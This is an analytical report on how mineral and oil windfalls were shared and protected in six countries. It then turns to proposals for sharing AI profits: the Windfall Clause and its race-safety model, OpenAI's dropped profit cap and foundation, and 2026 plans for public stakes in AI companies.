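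Another difficulty is finding someone with both the right and the desire to enforce the donor's rules. Only the government, BHP, the mining company and PNGSDP's members had the right. BHP no longer had any money at stake, and the government wanted the mine for itself. The villagers had the best reason to watch PNGSDP, but the contracts gave them no right to sue it.

BHP offered PNGSDP an interest-free loan facility of up to $100 million, which shrank each year and ended after three years. PNGSDP had to repay whatever it borrowed. The negotiators could instead have required BHP to pay for a clean-up if PNGSDP ran short, or let residents elect some of the directors.

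## What separated the arrangements that held from those that failed

| Case | What the public received | Who could check the money | What happened when power or prices changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | About 80% of Debswana's surplus | Government directors and, later, auctions; the public can't read the contract | The partnership survived the ruling party's defeat in 2024, but the state had spent its savings before the slump |
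| Norway | 78% of profit in tax, and more where the state owns stakes | Tax office, state partner in the licences, parliament | Parliament adjusted taxes to prices; governments of left and right have kept the spending rule since 2001 |
| Alaska | A one-eighth royalty on the old leases, plus oil taxes | Legislature, courts and voters | The principal is intact; dividends have fallen short of the formula since 2016 |
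| Chad | Under $5 a barrel in 2005, about $38 in 2008 | Outsiders could trace receipts, but the oversight board couldn't trace most spending | Parliament rewrote the law little more than two years after exports began |
| DR Congo | Royalties worth 1.6% of the ventures' sales, no dividends before 2020, and some tax | State auditors, years afterwards | Sicomines got new terms in 2024 with the same shareholding |
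| Papua New Guinea | A trust held 52%, later 63%, of the mine | The government, BHP and auditors, but not the villagers | Parliament took the shares in 2013; the trust kept its savings |

Only the Botswanan and Norwegian figures in the second column are shares of a surplus, so the six countries can't be ranked by that column. Norway comes closest to passing all three tests. Congo does worst on the first test, and Chad does worst on the third.

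### Eight explanations, and a case against each

State ownership doesn't explain why some arrangements held and others failed. Congo's side owned 32% of Sicomines and got little from it, while Alaska owns no stake in its oilfields and has a $91 billion fund. In Botswana and Norway, taxes brought in most of the money, and ownership mainly let officials see the costs. High taxes didn't guarantee success either, since Botswana took about as large a share as Norway and still used up its savings.

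A separate fund did little for Chad, whose parliament abolished one with $36 million in it. Making a spending rule law is not enough to make it work either. Politicians have overridden Alaska's statutory dividend formula for a decade, while Norway's spending guideline has lasted 25 years without legal force.

Chad's experience also suggests that publication is not a sufficient safeguard. Its oil receipts were easier to follow than Botswana's diamond contract, but Chadians had no way to act on what they learned. Payments to citizens are not necessary for an arrangement to hold, since Norway makes none and has saved more per resident than Alaska, which does pay its residents.

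Outside enforcement failed in Chad, where the World Bank could threaten to withhold loans from a government that no longer needed them. It partly succeeded in Papua New Guinea, where a Singapore court had authority over a company registered in Singapore.

The remaining factor is strong institutions, which were evidently not enough to make a government save. Norway had them in the 1970s and borrowed against oil it hadn't pumped. Alaska had them when its legislators spent the first $900 million, and Botswana had the same courts and elections after 2001 as before. But no country in the table with weak institutions kept its whole arrangement. The nearest exception was the trust's savings, which depended on Singapore's courts.

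### Comparisons inside one country

The six countries differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to prove much. Comparing how a single government treated two pools of money is more revealing. Alaska's legislators spent over $10 billion from ordinary reserves after 2014 but could not spend the Permanent Fund's principal without a constitutional amendment. Papua New Guinea's government took the trust's shares, which it could do through its own parliament, but failed to get the trust's savings. Chad abolished its fund for future generations but kept paying the oil region's share, which went to living people who would notice if it stopped.

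Similarly, Norway saved more after it had a fund and a spending rule than before, although high oil prices also helped.

These comparisons hold national history and culture roughly constant. They suggest that money lasts longer when the government needs someone else's consent to spend it, or when a particular group would be worse off without it.

### Does mineral wealth slow growth?

Larger samples can show whether the failures were typical. The economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner made the modern statistical argument for a resource curse in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (1997). They measured exports of farm products, minerals and fuels in 1970 as a share of GDP, and compared this with growth over the next twenty years. Across 95 developing countries, those with larger shares tended to grow more slowly. A share one standard deviation higher went with annual growth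 about one percentage point lower, enough to leave income almost a fifth lower after two decades.

The economists controlled for differences in starting income, trade policy, investment and government efficiency. Sachs and Warner (2001) reported that the result held when they added as many as nine other variables and when they removed unusual countries. The 1997 sample left out eight slow-growing oil exporters, including Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, for lack of data. Adding them would probably have strengthened the pattern.

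Waste alone can't explain the slow growth, because a government that squanders its oil money every year leaves the country poorer than it could be but doesn't necessarily slow its growth. Sachs and Warner suspected Dutch disease, which could do lasting harm if manufacturing firms learn from one another. They conceded that the evidence for this special role of manufacturing was somewhat speculative.

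Resource exports as a share of GDP are a flawed measure of resource wealth. If two countries each export $1 billion of oil, and one has a GDP of $2 billion and the other $20 billion, their export shares are 50% and 5%. The country with the smaller GDP looks ten times as rich in resources because the rest of its economy is small, perhaps for reasons unrelated to oil. The result also depends on the base year. Botswana's first large diamond mine opened in 1971, so a study that uses exports in 1970 classifies it as a country without diamonds and counts its later boom as ordinary growth.

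Institutions may explain why some resource-rich countries escaped the penalty on growth. Mehlum and colleagues concluded this after running the same regressions but letting the effect of resources vary with the quality of institutions. Resources lower national income where institutions are "grabber friendly", meaning that an ambitious person gains more by seizing rents than by starting a business, and raise it where institutions are "producer friendly". The penalty vanished only above 0.93 on an institutional index from 0 to 1, and just 15 of the 87 countries scored that high. Sachs and Warner had found no such role for institutions. The finding calls for caution because growth itself may improve a country's ratings.

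Good national institutions may not remove the problem entirely. Pouokam cites research showing that resource-rich American states grew more slowly than other states between 1986 and 2000, with less investment and schooling and more corruption, although all shared a federal constitution. *The Paradox of Plenty* (Dauvin and Guerreiro, 2016), a meta-analysis of the growth literature, traces part of the disagreement between studies to how researchers measured resources and whether they considered how easily those resources could be seized. The second point fits the contrast between Botswana's fenced diamond pipes and Sierra Leone's river gravel.

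### Oil and dictatorship after 1980

According to the political version of the resource curse, oil keeps dictators in power. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011 with data going back to 1800. They compared each country with its own past, because a country like Venezuela can differ from an oil-free country in many other ways. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen seemed to become more democratic, and the other 26 had no clear pattern.

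In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and agreed with this conclusion for the years before the 1970s. No country produced much oil per person before 1918, and for decades afterwards foreign companies kept most of the rent. Then governments nationalised the companies or forced new contracts on them. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

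From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Haber and Menaldo found that oil states had become slightly more democratic and concluded that oil did no harm. Andersen and Ross replied that oil states had fallen behind the rest of the world, which Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country tests could not show because they covered only countries with resources.

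The size of the effect is uncertain. If the change came in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross also say they can't prove that nationalisation was the cause. Still, their argument about recent decades is stronger than Haber and Menaldo's, because Haber and Menaldo's long series mostly covers years when governments had little oil money to misuse.

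This finding complicates the first of the three tests. A larger government take is good for citizens only if they have some control over the government, and under a dictator it may pay for the police who keep him in office. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, considers the evidence robust that petroleum prolongs authoritarian rule, increases some kinds of corruption and, in poorer countries under certain conditions, is linked to the outbreak of violent conflict. His claim is about petroleum, so the warning applies less clearly to diamonds or copper.

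### Do people watch windfalls less closely than taxes?

The theory of the rentier state assumes that people care more about how a government spends their taxes than about how it spends oil money. *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler, 2012) tested this assumption in Blora, a resource-rich district of Indonesia, shortly before a local election in 2010. Paler randomly divided 1,863 people from 93 villages into two groups. One group paid a simulated tax to the district and heard what share of its revenue came from taxes. The other paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls such as oil money and central government transfers.

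Paying tax made people more curious about the district budget, with 81% of the tax group wanting to learn more, against 76% of the windfall group. But it did not make them noticeably more active. About 78% of each group returned a political postcard, which took some effort.

Half of each group also received figures on how the district spent its money. Among people who had not seen the figures, those who had paid the tax were more critical of the incumbent government. The share who sent a critical postcard exceeded the share who sent a supportive one by 77 percentage points, compared with 71 in the windfall group. Among people who had seen the figures, the gap was 75 points in the tax group and 78 in the windfall group, which was not a statistically significant difference. Information about spending may therefore have some of the same effect as taxation.

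Paler published an article from this work, *Keeping the Public Purse*, in 2013. Researchers who reran her data and code reproduced seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's record on the article. They checked her calculations but did not repeat the experiment elsewhere.

People in Ghana and Uganda were equally willing to demand scrutiny of government spending whether the money came from taxes, oil or foreign aid. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2017), in *Taxation without representation*, asked them to sign petitions and donate money for that scrutiny, and about half did so in each case. The result was the same among richer, better-educated and taxpaying participants. The published version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (2019), offers two explanations: people hardly notice paying value-added tax because it is hidden in shop prices, and they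 feel strongly that all public revenue belongs to them.

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Paler's participants handed over a visible payment, while many Ghanaians and Ugandans pay taxes they barely see. Alvarado and colleagues (2024) ran a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, varying the source of the money but not the size of the budget. They found it easier to change people's sense of ownership over taxes than over windfalls, but low awareness of taxes weakened that sense. The feeling of ownership seems to matter more than the source of the revenue, and citizens can keep that feeling even when their government depends on oil revenue. None of these experiments could reproduce decades of life under a rentier state, in which the government also controls jobs and newspapers.

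### Telling the leaders or telling everyone

Whether information helps can depend on who receives it. *Using information to break the political resource curse in natural gas management* (Armand, Costa and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in 206 communities after companies found a huge gas field off northern Mozambique. The researchers randomly assigned the communities to four groups. In the first, only the local leader learned about the gas and how the country might manage it. In the second, citizens learned too. The third group also held meetings to discuss how to spend any future revenue, and the fourth received no information.

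When only leaders received the information, they did not pass it on, and villagers were no more likely to have heard of the gas than those in the comparison group. When the team told citizens directly, awareness rose by about 25 percentage points from a base of 68%.

The researchers then gave each leader 400 meticais to organise community meetings. Leaders in the comparison group spent an average of 313. Where only the leaders had learned about the gas, they spent about 60 less and appointed fewer of the most capable villagers to a task force. Where citizens had also learned about it, leaders spent almost the same on the meetings as the comparison group. Telling citizens too seems to have prevented most of the damage from telling leaders alone, though it did not make leaders more honest than those in the comparison group.

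Communities that held discussions were also more likely to decide by vote how to use a small grant. *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse* (Armand, Coutts and colleagues, 2020) found less violence where the campaign had reached citizens. These were short-term effects, measured before any large gas revenue arrived. The campaign did not prevent the Islamist insurgency that began in the province in October 2017 and has killed thousands of people.

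Evidence on national transparency schemes is weaker, because governments choose whether to join them. In 2017, Siri Rustad, Philippe Le Billon and Päivi Lujala reviewed evaluations of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative and concluded that it had succeeded in spreading the norm of disclosure, but they found much less evidence that it had improved people's lives. The initiative did bring Congo's secret Sicomines amendment to light, four years after the president agreed to it.

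IMF economists led by Jeffrey Davis found in 2001 that creating a savings fund often had no identifiable effect on government spending. Careful governments were more likely to set up funds, which made the funds look more effective than they were. Norway's experience is consistent with this, since its parliament had to agree to save before the fund could hold anything.

### The famous successes

Writers on resource wealth often cite Botswana and Norway as successes. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, asks why economies "such as Botswana or Norway" succeed while others fail. Pouokam draws lessons from the same pair, and Armand and colleagues' campaign presented them to Mozambican villagers as its two good examples, with Nigeria as the bad one.

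People chose these examples because they had succeeded, so it is easy to mistake any feature they share for the cause. Both countries have state shareholdings, but so does Congo. Andersen and Ross's objection to Haber and Menaldo, that looking only at countries that received a treatment can't show what it did, also applies here. A fair test of savings funds would compare every country that created one in a given decade, such as the 1990s, with similar countries that did not, and would include funds that are now forgotten. The six cases can't provide that test, and with eight explanations for six outcomes, several accounts could fit equally well.

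How well an arrangement seems to have held also depends on when it is judged. *Leveraging mining for accelerated development* (Brookings, February 2025) recommended Botswana as an exemplar after the country's mineral revenue had collapsed. Someone choosing a country to copy in 2013 would have had good reason to rank Botswana close to Norway, but would have missed how poorly its savings were protected.

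The failures were not a random sample either. Chad and Congo attract researchers because so much went wrong there, while countries with middling results get less attention. Comparing the best cases with the worst probably makes contract design look more decisive than it is.

### Which conclusions about design survive

The firmest conclusion is that a state should not rely on a minority share of profits that its partner calculates. A royalty or a profit tax is safer if officials can check the selling price and, for the tax, the costs. This follows from arithmetic and would hold without the Congo contracts, so it doesn't depend on which cases were chosen.

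Fairly good evidence from Alaska and Papua New Guinea supports putting savings where a government can't spend them on its own. In both places, the same politicians who took unprotected money left the protected savings alone. This arrangement protects only money already saved, not future income.

We can be moderately confident that publishing information to everyone, including how the government spends the money, helps. The Mozambican experiment was large and randomised, and Paler's results point the same way. But neither study measured effects over decades, and Chad's experience shows that an informed public also needs courts, elections or some other way to act.

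The argument that direct payments help protect a fund is weaker, because it rests on Alaska alone and the evidence there is mixed. The payments reduce poverty, which is a good reason to make them whether or not they protect the fund.

An outside lender's threats are a weak safeguard once the project is built. The evidence for this comes mainly from Chad, but the logic of the obsolescing bargain suggests the same is true elsewhere.

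How much any of these devices can achieve under a bad government remains unclear. If Mehlum and colleagues are right, most countries fall below the standard of government at which resource wealth stops doing harm, and a contract can't raise them to it. Foreign custody can keep some money safe in the meantime, but it may also put the money beyond the control of the people it is meant to help, as happened in Western Province.

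## The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's abandoned profit cap

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of any extremely large profits. They would sign before anyone knows which company will make a fortune, or whether any will, whereas governments have often bargained over minerals after a company had found them. No leading AI company is known to have signed such a contract. The nearest real test is the profit cap at OpenAI, which helped to fund the report. In 2019 OpenAI limited what its investors could earn and promised anything above that limit to a non-profit, but it dropped the limit in 2025.

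### What a signatory would owe

The clause measures a firm's yearly pre-tax profit against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, roughly today's level, and a firm makes a profit equal to 2% of it, or $2.4 trillion.

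| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $2,400 billion | $250.8 billion |

Under the Windfall Clause, the firm would give away a little over 10% of its profit. If its profit equaled 10% of world output, it would give away 18% of that profit. Norway takes 78% of oil profits, but that figure includes ordinary company tax, while payments under the clause would come on top of it.

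The 1% bracket is meant to get the firm and the recipients used to the payments while the sums are small. A firm that has paid for years will also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. Each higher rate applies only to profit above its threshold, so a firm always keeps at least half of each additional dollar and has no reason to stop just below a threshold.

In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing under the Windfall Clause. Only the oil company Saudi Aramco was above the 0.1% threshold. Apple has since passed that threshold, earning about $133 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year, but it would have owed less than $200 million.

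The schedule raises large sums only if one company makes most of the profit. If a single company's profits equaled 4.5% of world output, it would owe $851 billion. If five companies each made 0.9%, their total profit would be the same, but they would owe only $48 billion between them. Several successful AI companies could therefore earn an enormous windfall together and owe little of it under the clause.

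### The legal case and the reasons to sign

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interests. A shareholder might object that giving away $250 billion doesn't benefit the company. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. Delaware judges rarely second-guess business decisions, but they require corporate gifts to be reasonable and use the federal limit on charitable deductions, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that courts had upheld corporate giving in all seven cases where shareholders had challenged it.

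The report compares the clause to stock options. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. The options would have been absurd pay for the head of a small company if the directors had known their future value, but they were probably a reasonable bet at the time.

To show how little the promise could cost, the report uses the example of a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. Because the world economy would be larger by then, the firm would owe $488 billion a year. The report puts the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave that year. This figure applies a 10% discount rate by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives a cost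 of about $1.1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

But the cost of the promise depends on the probability of a windfall. For a firm that today has a 10% chance of earning 2% of world output every year from 2036, the promise would cost about $106 billion at the same discount rate, and a director would struggle to describe that as an ordinary gift. The legal argument was strongest when windfall profits seemed remote. It is also still a prediction, since no court has ruled on such a promise.

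A company that signed would benefit early and pay later, if at all. According to the report, signing would earn goodwill from customers and make it easier to recruit researchers who care about how AI is used. The report also predicts that governments would be less inclined to tax heavily or seize a company that had already agreed to share its profits, which would protect the company against the obsolescing bargain.

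The report's mining precedent is discouraging on this point. In 1946 Union Minière, a Belgian company that had made huge profits from Congolese uranium, offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare because it feared criticism and nationalisation. The governor declined, since accepting would have drawn attention to how much the company was making. Independent Congo nationalised the company's mines two decades later, and they became the core of Gécamines.

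Another problem is that the firms that volunteer may be those furthest from a windfall, because the promise costs a firm more the closer it is to one. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a firm's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect such profits soon.

### Who would receive the money

The report leaves open whether to divide the money by country or by person, and whether poorer countries should come first. It says that whoever distributes the money should spend it effectively, be accountable, seem legitimate to the public and be acceptable to the firms, but that these aims conflict.

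It describes three possible recipients. A fund run by experts could make grants to the projects that seemed to do the most for human welfare. A trust could hold the money equally for every living person. A group of specialist teams could use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, overseen by a body with members from governments, AI firms and the public.

The equal trust would be the easiest to explain, but $250.8 billion divided among about 8.2 billion people is only about $31 each, and reaching everybody would use up part of that. The same money spent on malaria prevention or other cheap health programmes would probably do more good, though fewer people would feel they had received a share.

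In the United States, usually only a state attorney general can sue the managers of a charity for misusing its money, and few have much incentive to do so. The report suggests giving an outside party a contractual right to inspect the expert fund and sue its managers. The villagers below the Ok Tedi mine had no such right against the trust that BHP created for them.

### A race in which everyone has signed

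The clause might also make AI development safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines this by adding the clause to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's earlier mathematical model of an AI race.

In the model, each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the world avoids disaster. A firm gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if a rival wins safely. That last value depends on "enmity", a number that measures how bad a rival's victory seems compared with a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, a safe victory by a rival is worth half as much as one's own.

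Suppose two firms know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The second firm could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2, which would make winning worth 0.2. Losing is also worth 0.2, half of the leader's 0.4, so the second firm has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the second firm would gain by taking the extra risk. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

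A Windfall Clause lowers enmity because losing matters less when the winner has to give much of the prize away. The size of the reduction depends on how much the firms value the cause that receives the money. Suppose the winner must donate half, and the firms consider a dollar donated to be worth 80% of a dollar kept. In the model, enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader keeps less of the prize but is much more likely to get one, so its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65. The loser's expected payoff also rises.

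In Bova and colleagues' standard case, two firms sign the clause before they know who is ahead. Without a clause, the average risk of disaster in their model is 23%. If both firms pledge the whole prize, the risk falls to zero, and they still expect to do better than without the pledge as long as they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. That threshold is lower when the race is more dangerous. Most firms would still prefer to have the clause after learning who was ahead, so an early promise would be fairly stable.

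These results depend on large donations. The illustrative schedule requires a company to donate 10% of its profits when they equal 2% of world output, and at that rate the leader's safety in the example rises only from 0.40 to about 0.44. In this model, a clause that companies might plausibly accept would therefore do little for safety.

In the model, the clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs, including any in countries that distrust each other. The model assumes that there is one winner and one round, that the winner keeps its promise, that firms know exactly how much risk they are taking, and that a disaster hurts all firms equally. Bova and colleagues suggest that later work allow several winners, renegotiation and competitors other than firms. Allowing several winners would matter most, since more than one company is near the front of the present race.

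### Renamed profits and late payments

A firm that owes money on its profit has a reason to report less of it, as the foreign partners in Congo's copper mines did. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they are. If the firm sold its valuable technology to an outsider, the sale price would count as profit. These rules deal well with profit moved between companies in the same group, but a firm could still reduce its profit by overpaying its staff and executives, or a supplier that its own shareholders control. O'Keefe also worried in his talk that companies might come to be run for insiders, with shareholders unable to stop them. Their report suggests basing payments on the firm's stock market value, which is harder to push down without angering shareholders, but then a firm might owe money in a year when it made a loss.

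A later board might also try to escape the promise. It could not do so by a vote, because the clause would be a contract with an outside recipient. But it might persuade the recipient to accept easier terms, or fight the recipient in court for years with far better lawyers. The report's remedies include choosing a country with strong courts, making the firm pay the recipient's legal fees and giving the recipient shares in the firm. These would help against an ordinary defaulter, but nobody knows whether any court could enforce a contract against a company that earned several per cent of world output.

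*Predistribution over Redistribution*, an essay by Saffron Huang and Sam Manning for the Collective Intelligence Project, argues that the main problem with the Windfall Clause is that payments start too late. The large ones begin only when a firm's profit passes 1% of world output. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4% of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and the government broke it up. Huang and Manning expect governments to split, regulate or nationalise an AI company before it reaches the threshold. If they did not, the company would be powerful enough to ignore the clause, so the recipients would get little in either case.

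The essay says that a company whose profits equal 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits, but the clause's schedule gives 1.81% of world output, which is about 18% of the company's profits. The error makes the clause look much weaker than it is, but does not affect the argument about timing.

Huang and Manning would rather spread the means of profiting from AI before the wealth concentrates. They suggest wider ownership of AI companies, shared computing power, support for more languages before a model's release, and tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. These measures could help people now, even if no company ever earns a windfall. But most give people no claim on a company's profits, so they would not replace the clause if a windfall did arrive. Huang and Manning accept that redistribution may still be necessary. Early measures also cost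 companies or governments money now, while the clause costs little to sign because its payments start so late.

Others object that elected governments, not companies and their chosen charities, should decide how to spend such sums. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a tax would often be more legitimate and easier to enforce, but reply that a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it, and the winning company will probably be in a rich one. This is a good argument for sending some of the money abroad, but a weaker one for letting a company help choose who spends it, which the 2020 report also allows as a way to win firms over. *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter conference version by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), suggested reducing a firm's donations if they and its taxes together became too heavy.

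### OpenAI caps its investors' returns

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise capital, with the non-profit in control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and later investors had lower caps. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit. O'Keefe described this at the time as somewhat similar to the Windfall Clause, although the cap was far stricter once it applied, because the non-profit would receive all the excess.

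The cap was also easier to change because it was part of OpenAI's own structure and no outside recipient held a contract that could block an amendment. In 2023 *The Economist* reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would rise to about 620 times after ten years.

OpenAI decided to remove the caps as it sought much larger investments. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to employees in May 2025 that the arrangement had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Investors also pressed for the change. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, could have cut its contribution to a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues had called it a valid concern that investors might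 prefer companies that had not promised to share windfall profits.

Altman's argument explains why OpenAI needed ordinary shares to compete for capital, but not why the public should receive less if OpenAI made extreme profits. A cap of 100 times the original investment takes nothing from an investor in a moderately successful company.

### The 2025 settlement

OpenAI first planned for the non-profit to give up control of the business, but abandoned that plan in May 2025 after opposition from former employees, charities and others, and after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. When the restructuring took effect in October, the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit became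 the OpenAI Foundation and remained in control (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The foundation received about 26% of the shares and a warrant, a right to obtain more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal in return for several conditions. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. The foundation also had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors did not sit on the company's board.

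The last condition shows how much the two boards overlapped. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of the foundation's directors also served on the company's board. The consumer group Public Citizen argued that such a foundation would not really control the company, since the non-profit had shown little sign of restraining it before. Other critics argued that the profits above the caps already belonged to a charity that existed to benefit humanity, and that OpenAI was handing them to investors.

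Whether the non-profit lost money from the change depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had allowed investors and employees to receive $1 trillion in total (the real figure is not public). If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the old arrangement could have left the non-profit with nothing, while a 26% stake would bring it $260 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, compared with $1.3 trillion from its shares, plus whatever the warrant added. The non-profit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI paid out about $1.35 trillion.

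The critics are therefore right about the extreme outcomes, which were the reason for having a cap. The warrant partly makes up for losing the cap, but when OpenAI announced the deal, it did not say how many shares the warrant would bring. But if the caps had risen by 20% a year, as reported, returns might never have reached them, so a comparison with a fixed cap makes the old arrangement look better than it was.

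### A rich foundation with little cash

The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the largest US charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The foundation had started the year with about $14 million on hand.

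OpenAI would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause. EconoTimes puts its revenue at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, or 0.04% of world output, so it would be below the lowest threshold even if it had no costs. The foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI has become very valuable long before any windfall. It would also entitle the foundation to a larger fraction of profit than the illustrative schedule requires until OpenAI's profits reached about 13% of world output. This comparison ignores taxes and assumes that the company does not dilute the stake by issuing new shares.

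Spending has been much smaller. The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a report on the tax filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion. But it is not legally a private foundation, so it has no such minimum. It also cannot spend shares until it sells them, and a foundation that grew this quickly would probably waste money by trying to give away billions at once. The public therefore cannot tell from the size of the endowment when the money will be spent.

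The OpenAI Foundation also chooses the causes it supports, and it lists three priorities: life sciences and curing diseases, protection against the risks of AI, and support for civil society. These are reasonable choices, but the people meant to benefit had no vote on them and own none of the shares. OpenAI has separately proposed a public fund for citizens.

Like Ok Tedi's trust, the foundation owns shares in the company it is supposed to restrain. If its safety committee stopped a model and the company lost a tenth of its value, the foundation's shares would lose about $14 billion in value at the company's end-2025 valuation, many times what the foundation has paid out in grants. Under the attorneys general's rule on safety decisions, the company's directors may not consider shareholders' losses, but the foundation's directors would still know what the decision had cost their own programmes.

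## Plans for public shares in AI companies and for sharing across borders

In 2026, OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Donald Trump each suggested ways to give Americans a more direct stake in AI companies than the OpenAI Foundation provides. The suggestions ranged from a voluntary gift of 5% of a company's shares to a compulsory transfer of half. People in other countries would receive nothing from these, and separate plans for sharing between countries involve much smaller sums.

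### OpenAI's fund and the 5% idea

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper that called for a "Public Wealth Fund". Every citizen would have a stake in the fund and receive its returns directly, according to passages quoted in Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. OpenAI's paper left open who would put money into the fund. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called its ideas "a starting point for discussion" and reported more than 400 responses. It later announced grants to 14 outside projects in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

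OpenAI had also been in talks with the government for over a year about donating shares to start such a fund, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving 5% of its shares. Under the proposal, Anthropic, Google and Meta would each give 5% too, and the shares would go into a government vehicle modelled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's 5% was worth $42.6 billion and Anthropic's $48.25 billion at the valuations in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026).

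The proposal still lacks most of its terms. OpenAI has not said publicly who would vote the shares or when Americans would receive any money. The fund's lifespan is also unclear. Alaska's fund is permanent, but The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?* describes a plan to sell all the shares over ten years. When the talks became public, no other lab had signalled that it would join, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The transfer might also need an act of Congress.

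### Trump's stakes and the children's accounts

Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner in the industry, as quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred such "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that officials considered putting the shares in either a sovereign wealth fund or Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

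The United States has no national sovereign wealth fund. Trump ordered officials to plan one in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute pointed out that an executive order cannot create it (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Federal agencies have instead bought stakes one company at a time. Schena counts 30 such deals, worth $27 billion, between January 2025 and July 2026. They include a stake in the chipmaker Intel, of about 10%, whose value had grown to five times what the government paid (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*). Any income from these stakes goes to the government, and no rule sets aside a share for citizens.

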